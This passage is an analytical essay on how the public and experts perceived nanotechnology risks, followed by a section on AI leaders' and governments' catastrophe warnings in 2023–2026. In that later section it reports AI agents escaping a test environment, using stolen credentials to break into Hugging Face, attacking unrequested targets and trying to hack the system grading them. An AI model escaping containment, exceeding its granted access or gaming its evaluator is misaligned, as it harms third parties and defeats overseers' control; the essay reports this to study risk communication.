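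Moore's comparison with the United States supports the same conclusion. In a 2001 ABC News poll, 52 percent of Americans said GM food was unsafe, but they went on buying it, which she attributed to their trust in the Food and Drug Administration. By her own account, however, almost three-quarters of processed food contained unlabeled GM ingredients, so many shoppers may not have known what they were eating, which weakens her evidence. Still, if trust mattered as much as she and Mody thought, nanotechnology's leaders could not have protected their field just by proving that self-copying robots were impossible.

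### Rip's folk theories

Arie Rip, one of the two Dutch scholars who later traced how molecular manufacturing fell off the agenda, studied these assumptions in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). Rip uses "folk theory" to mean a general belief that people form from experience and use to decide what to do, without checking it systematically. Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* describes three that he found in the field.

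Rip disputed Colvin's "wow-to-yuck" pattern, in which the public welcomes a technology and then turns on it. He argued that genetic engineering had not followed this pattern, because people had been uneasy about it since the 1970s. He also questioned the "hype cycle" made popular by the consulting firm Gartner, in which inflated expectations lead to disappointment and then to modest, useful products. Rip thought this was a plausible story that people had mistaken for an empirical finding. The story also made exaggeration seem normal, or even necessary.

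He called the third "nanophobia-phobia", meaning scientists' fear of the public's fear. Insiders worried so much about how people might react that, in his words, "concerns about possible public concern" became self-sustaining. Many dreaded a film adaptation of *Prey*, for example. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society's *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006) summarizes a precedent he had found in 1982, when he compared chemists' attitudes to chemistry with the general public's. The chemists liked chemistry more than the public did, but the public was much less hostile to it than the chemists expected.

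Mody describes interviews by Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison that suggest how scientists kept such beliefs. Around 2005 she talked to nanoscientists, most of them physicists and chemists, who were sure that public worries about nanoparticles had no scientific merit. Only one had read any peer-reviewed research on the toxicity of nanomaterials. Almost all had learned what they knew from general news sources such as CNN or the New York Times, yet they thought the public was irrational for relying on the same kinds of sources.

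A folk theory can still be true, and Rip's examples do not prove this one false. Surveys and experiments are a better test, provided we distinguish whether people had heard of nanotechnology, whether they feared it, and whether they trusted the people in charge.

### What the surveys found

Most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. McCray (2013), in *Let Us Prey*, cites a 2006 survey in which 42 percent had heard nothing about it and another 27 percent only a little. The survey came after Joy's essay, *Prey* and the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley. Later publicity did not change much. In *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (2015), a report by SCIMEP, a University of Wisconsin research group, 74 percent of respondents were uninformed about nanotechnology and 59 percent did not think it was an important issue.

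Cobb and Macoubrie (2004), in *Public perceptions about nanotechnology*, surveyed 1,536 American adults by telephone soon after the worst of the publicity. Most knew little about nanotechnology, but more expected benefits than harm. The most common fear, named by 31.9 percent, was losing privacy. An arms race came next at 23.8 percent, and 18.6 percent worried about breathing in particles that would build up in the body.

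People who knew of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* viewed nanotechnology more favorably than other people. The novel did not necessarily cause this, because people who already like technology may be more likely to pick up a thriller about it. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that Crichton was turning the country against the field. The same people were somewhat less willing to trust business leaders to keep them safe.

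Terre Satterfield of the University of British Columbia and colleagues pooled 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by three to one. But 44 percent had no opinion, which surprised the researchers. If everyone else took a side, about 42 percent were favorable and 14 percent unfavorable. Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech* stressed how easily such opinions could change.

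The most direct test of whether scientists understood the public was a 2007 study, *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 nanotechnology researchers by mail. They chose the researchers from about 1,000 American authors whose work in the field had at least five citations. Mody gives figures for four of the risks.

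| Possible result of nanotechnology | Public who expected it | Scientists who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
| Loss of US jobs | 38% | 6% |
| An arms race | 33% | 15% |
| New health problems | 20% | 30% |

The public was also more worried than the scientists about terrorists and self-replicating robots, and less worried about pollution. About 60 percent of the scientists and 70 percent of the public did not respond, so small differences may not mean much. But the gap on jobs, 38 percent to 6 percent, is too large to dismiss for that reason.

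Christine Peterson had named jobs, weapons and surveillance among four dangers in her 2003 testimony to Congress. On these points the public was closer to her than to the scientists who had shut out her side. The field's leaders had told people to worry about toxicity instead, but it seems to have been mainly the scientists who did. Federal spending reflected the scientists' concerns. According to Mody, the NNI planned to spend $76.4 million on health and environmental research in 2009, and $40.7 million on education, outreach and all other social questions combined.

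People were fairly relaxed about nanotechnology but less sure about the institutions that would oversee it. Scheufele and colleagues found that people trusted university and industry scientists for information about nanotechnology far more than they trusted regulators or the news media. In a 2005 study by Jane Macoubrie, described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005), Americans welcomed the possible medical uses but were concerned about the lack of research on long-term harm, and wanted to be sure that government and companies could manage the risks.

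### How information divided people

Surveys had regularly found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it better, which encouraged the hope that education would win over the rest. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this hope in an online experiment on about 1,850 Americans, reported in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), a working paper for a 2009 article in Nature Nanotechnology.

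About 1,500 participants read only a two-sentence description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and one on its possible risks, such as harm to the lungs and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant more benefit. A separate questionnaire measured their values. "Individualists" favored free markets and private choice, while "communitarians" put more weight on the common good. "Hierarchs" were comfortable with established authority, and "egalitarians" resented inequality.

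The extra information left the overall average almost unchanged, at 2.65 instead of 2.66, but it moved two groups in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. The gap between the groups reversed and grew from 0.08 points to 0.24.

Kahan and colleagues also explained why people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it. In the group without the extra information, 81 percent of those already familiar with the subject thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, which knowledge of nanotechnology would not explain. People with certain values seem to have been more likely both to look into new technology and to approve of it.

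Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, concluded that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM food, though they did not think this was inevitable. Nanotechnology has not followed that path. One reason may be that the effect in the experiment was small, a gap of 0.24 on a four-point scale. A more important reason is probably that most people outside the experiment never read those two paragraphs or anything like them.

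The experiment gives scientists some excuse for caution, since it suggests that even balanced information could start an argument. But it does not suggest that discussing risks would have turned most people against the field. In a later national survey, NC State researchers and colleagues in Arizona found that mentioning risks as well as benefits raised support for medical and enhancement uses among people who had heard of nanotechnology. It lowered support among those who had not, "but not by much".

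### Protests, a bombing and a missing word

France had the most serious public conflict. It began in Grenoble, where local authorities and the Atomic Energy Commission put €193 million into a research complex called Minatec without first holding a public debate. A small activist group called Pièces et Main d'œuvre ("parts and labor") wrote pamphlets against the project and demonstrated at its opening in June 2006. In *From Nano Backlash to Public Indifference*, Bensaude-Vincent (2021) writes that the group was attacking how a technical elite made decisions, and saw nanotechnology as a continuation of the city's long involvement in military research. She was not a neutral observer, since she led VivAgora, which ran public debates on the subject.

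In 2009 the French government asked its National Commission for Public Debates to hold 17 meetings around the country. Activists announced a boycott in Pièces et Main d'œuvre's *Debat bunker* (2009), which repeated the slogan that getting people to participate is getting them to accept. After one or two peaceful meetings, protesters disrupted the rest with noise and theatrical gestures, and the organizers canceled debates in five cities. The organizers had planned for 10,000 to 15,000 participants and got 3,216, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le gouvernement s'engage*. The last discussions took place online from what the newspaper called "bunkers". A speaker in the Assemblée nationale called the disruption a denial of democracy.

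The activists had a point about the timing, since the government asked for opinions after it had made the main research decisions. Bensaude-Vincent says the government then took two years to announce two modest measures, a website for dialogue and another for information, and carried out neither. The backlash was real, but a few committed people led it, and it was mainly about power, so stronger denials of gray goo would not have prevented it.

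The worst incident was in Mexico, where a parcel bomb injured two professors in August 2011 at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology outside Mexico City. A small anti-technology group claimed responsibility and denounced nanotechnology, warning of self-replicating machines. The group did treat Drexler's scenario as a reason for violence, seven years after he had called gray goo an obsolete distraction. But it was hostile to modern technology in general, and scientists' denials or a friendlier public probably wouldn't have changed its mind.

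In November 2006 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles as pesticides. Amazon and Sharper Image then removed references to nanotechnology from their descriptions of such products, which included food containers. Scheufele and colleagues say the public hardly noticed. The retailers seem to have been more worried about regulation than about frightening customers, and three years earlier L.L. Bean had been advertising stain-resistant "Nano-Care" trousers in its catalog. But removing the references left shoppers with one less way to learn what they were buying.

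### Early public engagement

Britain went furthest in asking people what they thought. After the controversies over mad cow disease and GM food, many officials there stopped believing that ignorance caused distrust and that more facts would fix it. Social scientists called that belief the "deficit model" and proposed "upstream engagement", in which the public discusses a technology while its direction can still be changed. The Royal Society's 2004 report endorsed the idea.

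In the summer of 2005, a citizens' jury in Halifax, sponsored by Greenpeace and the University of Cambridge, spent eight evenings on nanotechnology and heard six witnesses. A project called Nanodialogues ran four more exercises in 2006 and 2007, including one on whether to use nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater. Richard Jones, who advised the British research councils, describes the results in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*.

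*Democratic Technologies*, the Nanotechnology Engagement Group's 2007 review of these efforts, found that participants were excited about uses in medicine and renewable energy, but some were uneasy about toxic particles and about who would control the technology. Robert Doubleday of the University of Cambridge, whose work Mody cites, found similar views. Learning more led participants to ask whether companies' short-term interests were steering nanotechnology, but it did not make them dislike it.

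The reviewers also found that organizers were often unclear about the purpose of an exercise, and that the bodies meant to benefit from it had no good way to use the results. Skeptics could therefore suspect that officials only wanted approval for decisions they had already made, which was also the French activists' complaint.

One public consultation did have a visible effect. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, with 22 people in each city, to help it decide which medical uses of nanotechnology to fund. Participants considered six topics and preferred early diagnosis and better-targeted drugs, because they liked technologies that gave patients more control. They were uneasy about devices that would diagnose a condition and treat it automatically. The council's expert advisers then recommended the two topics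 the participants had preferred. The experts might have chosen them anyway, but Jones says the workshops significantly influenced the decision.

VivAgora's members also concluded from the French debate that organizers should not dismiss gray goo or invisible spying devices as fantasy, as the field's leaders had done. They reasoned that people often express worries about values and power through such stories.

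### Why most people stayed calm

The leaders' strategy may not explain why people stayed calm. Scientists had told the public that the machines were impossible, but a denial can only reassure people who hear it, and in 2006 most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Alarm was already low in 2003, when gray goo was in the newspapers. In *Public Engagement with Nanoscale Science and Engineering*, Carol Lynn Alpert of Boston's Museum of Science called the apocalyptic scenarios a "sideshow". She cited a survey at a Chicago museum in which very few visitors mentioned science-fiction fears, and some of those who did were joking.

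The denials may have had more effect on journalists and campaigners, who could have spread the fear. Greenpeace, for example, set gray goo aside in 2003, but it had its own scientific advisers, and nobody has shown that it was following Smalley or Roco.

Engagement is even less likely to explain the calm. The 2008 workshops involved 88 people in a country of about 60 million. France held the largest debate and had the most trouble. These exercises may have improved some decisions, but they were far too small to influence national opinion.

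The best explanation is that few people were paying attention. Nerlich (2018), in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, recalls that academics had expected a public outcry and that none came. She leaves open whether this was despite all the engagement or because of it. Her comparison with synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms, helps to answer the question. That field had no Drexler, Joy or Crichton, and so no frightening vision of that kind to disown, but public interest in it fizzled out as well. (She suspected that AI would be different, because many people had already heard of it.)

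The public paid little attention to nanotechnology, which doesn't show that people trusted it, and no serious accident ever tested their calm. The closest test was the 2006 recall of Magic Nano. Many scholars expected it to set off a crisis, but it did not. A proven case of illness or death from nanoparticles might have done so, particularly if companies had hidden the risk.

Jones's own retrospective is more about excessive promises than fear. In *Between promise, fear and disillusion*, a Soft Machines summary of a 2018 conference paper, he describes real achievements alongside a growing disappointment with technology as economic growth slowed. Nerlich quotes him explaining that scientists have to argue for funding, and that the benefits they claim then tend to grow to "bubble proportions". The field's leaders had tried hard to control the frightening half of Drexler's vision, but had much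 less reason to restrain the hopeful half, which helped them raise money.

The field had reason to worry. Europe's rejection of GM food was recent and expensive, and the polls could not rule out a similar reaction once people learned more about nanotechnology. But the field mistakenly treated a possible backlash as imminent and assumed that gray goo would cause it. It could have asked people what worried them. When pollsters did ask, people mostly named jobs, privacy, weapons and who was in charge, and a chemist could not settle any of those concerns by saying that assemblers were impossible.

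## How AI developers and governments talk about catastrophe, 2023–2026

Nanotechnology's leaders denied that their field could cause a catastrophe, but since 2023 the heads of several frontier AI developers have said that theirs might. Other executives have tried to sound calmer, as did the British and American governments in 2025. Critics disagree about the purpose of these warnings, and most of the useful evidence comes from how the companies behaved in the second half of 2026.

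### From one sentence to a call to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, signed it, but no leading developer stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did hundreds of researchers. The statement didn't commit them to any action, which probably made it easier to sign.

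In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026), but urged people to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way. He also argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

That July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had got out of their test environment. The agents had used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits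 Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

A few days later, on September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, during the Hugging Face break-in, the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

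Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much from weak models about how powerful ones go wrong, but that an extra year or two had since become valuable.

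On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It would also delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, points out that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait was less than a quarter of the minimum he proposed. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

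Some critics thought Anthropic was not alarmed enough. Olson (2026) responded to the September essay with a column titled *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. The Council on Foreign Relations criticized an earlier Anthropic report, which had said that slowing development would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible. The council's response, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, argued that the company had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

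### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They were moving their own systems to newer encryption standards, which do not share the weaknesses, by the first half of 2027.

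The companies took a calm tone, saying that the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public" and that anyone could deal with the problem by following the government's advice. The government was less consistent. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information on December 2. In a statement with two other federal bodies the same day, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. These descriptions may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them.

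The companies also defended the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Twelve weeks earlier, Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. He could answer that testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from giving it more of them. However, the argument about adversaries applies to both, and he had used a version of it in January against slowing down at all.

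### How governments dropped the word "safety"

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the same time. But at the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

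Three days after that speech, Britain renamed its organization the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the center kept the job of testing models for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

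The new names were at most partly a retreat from talk of catastrophe, though many people took them that way. The British government moved away from bias, which already affects people, but kept its focus on weapons that might kill thousands. The American change was a clearer political signal, because Lutnick presented it as a victory for innovators over regulators, but his department also kept the most dangerous subjects.

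The names were also a poor guide to what came later, because the American government dropped "safety" and then adopted a term that implies a much more powerful technology. By December 2026 its security agencies were referring to "SI companies", short for Super Intelligence, which would have sounded like science fiction in a government notice three years earlier. Amodei also mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

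### Softer language and attacks on "doomers"

Sam Altman's language has changed more than once. In 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He signed the extinction statement in 2023. In June 2025, in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff toward superintelligence had begun and that so far it was much less weird than one might expect. He still listed the problem of making such systems do what people want as the first one to solve, so he had changed the mood more than the argument. In September 2026 he and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's call to slow down, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

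Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has been more consistently cheerful. In a 6,500-word essay in August 2026, he wrote that it was "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, Wilkins (2026) took this as a likely jab at Amodei and argued that executives like Zuckerberg were treating public anger as a messaging problem, when people were angry about the effects of AI and data centers on their lives.

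Some attacks have been much more direct. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". People who dislike such warnings often call those who make them "doomers", a word that lumps together people who think disaster is certain and people who think it is possible. Amodei's advice to "avoid doomerism" shows how much the label had come to matter. He wanted to warn people about the danger without being mistaken for those he considered sensational, whom he blamed for a backlash after 2023 and 2024.

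### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The alleged leak was to an outside AI safety organization, which the first reports did not name.

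The researchers replied on October 8 with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, in which they denied mishandling information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI's statements about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. The next day OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns.

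Chan gives the most detail about the researchers' work. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

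Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has not said what information the three shared. A company that builds valuable and dangerous systems has good reasons to enforce confidentiality rules, and people can break them with good intentions. But the researchers' worry about their colleagues does not depend on who was right. If safety staff do not know which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired, many will probably talk to evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing clear rules for these conversations, even if it never discusses the three cases.

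### What METR found at Anthropic

METR also worked inside Anthropic that year, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It examined internal data on models, computing power and the use of AI in research, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models for the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

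METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

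The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and a reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from that threshold than its own staff did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

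METR also made its own estimate, which covers a longer period. Anthropic tracks its models with a combined score from many benchmarks, and METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

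Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a company calling for a slower race, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR kept the right to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose the existence of the redactions.

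### Sincere belief

Some evidence supports taking the warnings at face value. Altman wrote about the threat before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed the 2023 statement though neither ran an AI developer. Even Karpf, one of Amodei's sharper critics, writes that he believes Amodei's concern is genuine. Outsiders have also investigated some of the events the warnings describe, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

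The usual objection is that nobody who believed this would keep building the technology. Amodei answers that other companies or authoritarian states would build it anyway, probably with less care, and that a leading company can influence the rest of the industry to adopt better practices. His position is coherent, and he has held some form of it since Anthropic's founding. It is also very convenient, because it gives him a safety reason to do what is also profitable. People can sincerely believe a convenient argument, so the objection is a stronger reason to doubt Amodei's conclusions than to doubt his honesty.

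### A sales pitch

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both true and good advertising. AI companies spend enormous amounts of money, and investors need a reason to believe that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. A warning that the technology could cause extinction gives them one. He reasons that customers will assume a system capable of ending civilization can also handle their e-mail. He points out that the 2023 letter used much the same language as the warnings of 2026, and that investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars between the two.

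Coxon had anticipated the charge in his resignation post, where he wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade ends and denied that this was "a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. That makes his argument hard to refute but also weaker than it first appears, because it no longer bears on whether the speakers are honest or the danger is real.

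The evidence that the warnings help sell AI is mixed. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, not extinction. If fear sold the product, the companies would presumably have used it in their commercials. Zuckerberg, who also has a product to sell, evidently thinks talk of doom is bad for business. Serazio's case is stronger for investors, who care how powerful the technology might become and don't have to like it. But the investment after 2023 is weak evidence even for that, because the products also improved a great deal and gained many paying customers.

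METR's finding doesn't fit this reading well. We would expect a company using the danger to advertise its power to exaggerate how much AI was speeding up its research, but Anthropic's public report in August understated it. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarming people or to avoid admitting that it was near its own threshold, and neither motive has much to do with selling AI by frightening investors.

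### A bid for favorable rules

Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that suit it. A company that already has lawyers, evaluators and safety teams can comply with rules that would burden a smaller rival. Karpf makes a more careful version of the argument from the opposite political direction. He writes that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already has. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Banks tolerate on-site government supervisors because the law requires it, but an AI company could withdraw a voluntary evaluator's access. The evaluators might also hope for much better-paid jobs at the company they are checking. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts it approved before the company collapsed.

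METR's November reports are a first test of this worry. METR published a conclusion that embarrassed Anthropic, its host, so Anthropic had not simply captured it. But Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, and no law prevented it from ending the arrangement.

A leaked bill provides stronger evidence about Anthropic's motives. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft federal AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could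 pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought that passing it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than passing no new law. He concluded that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have outweighed its safety concerns. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas Anthropic had advocated for months into legal language, left out some newer proposals, and had gone to only a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced,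 arguing that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so offering a weak one was a bad sign even if Anthropic privately wanted more. Anthropic then promised revisions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft suggests that Anthropic's interests influenced what it asked for, though not quite in the way Sacks described. A company trying to burden its rivals would want strict rules, but critics complained that this draft was too lenient toward every frontier developer, including Anthropic. It looks more like ordinary lobbying for mild regulation than an attempt to use fear to get tough regulation, even though Anthropic's chief executive was telling the public that the danger was growing. Amodei's November principles were considerably tougher, but by then the leak had given him a reason to look tougher.

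### A distraction from present harms

Another group of critics thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, made this argument in reply to the 2023 open letter. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They argued that warnings about hypothetical future machines let those companies avoid answering for what they do now. Lawmakers have limited time, and executives may find a conversation about superintelligence more flattering than one about biased software. The British government's decision to stop focusing on bias when it renamed its institute fits this argument well.

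Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants more in every group. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. The experiments did not test how ministers and legislators divide their time or money, which is where a distraction would do the most damage.

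### What the warnings have cost

These readings overlap, so a single statement rarely supports only one of them. The most useful evidence is what the speaker stands to lose by giving a warning. An executive's warning is weak evidence of his beliefs if he would gain from making it even without believing it, and stronger evidence if making it would do more harm than good to anyone who did not believe it.

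By this standard, the 2023 sentence provided almost no evidence of sincerity, at least for the executives. Coxon's resignation is much better evidence, because he left the industry while his employer was preparing to go public. The three OpenAI researchers also lost their jobs, but not by choice, and OpenAI denies that their concerns were the reason.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei writes that the company has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission, but this is his own account. Letting METR in did lead to public criticism, and a six-week delay in training could hurt the company commercially if competitors do not wait. But Amodei announced the delay after the company's shares had gone on sale, and Parekh reports that they rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is not enough to show why. Investors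 may have expected something worse, or may have thought a legal speed limit would protect the leading company. Karpf's objection that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public" is still a serious one.

It would be strong evidence of sincerity if Anthropic held back a finished model for months while a rival overtook it, or supported a strict law that its own staff expected to reduce its income. Internal documents would also let historians compare what executives told investors in private with what they wrote for the public. If executives described extinction as a danger in their essays but as a sign of market potential in their presentations, the sales-pitch reading would be much stronger. For now, it seems most likely that Amodei believes what he says about the danger, and that Anthropic's commercial interests have influenced the remedies it proposes more than the risks it describes.

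### What the public thinks

Many Americans dislike AI. Serazio calls it a deeply unpopular technology, and Wilkins writes that people who once looked forward to new tech products now feel worn out by AI-generated "slop" and data centers.

This does not show that the executives' warnings caused the hostility. Neither of those complaints is about extinction, and Wilkins was writing in August, before Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might trust Amodei more because he agrees, or less because he runs one of the companies responsible.

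Researchers have studied trust in AI a great deal, but hardly ever in a way that would answer this question. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and 2025. Most were surveys, and only 12.4 percent used survey experiments, which can show what causes an opinion to change. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, but almost none of the studies were about artificial general intelligence, the subject of most of the catastrophic warnings.

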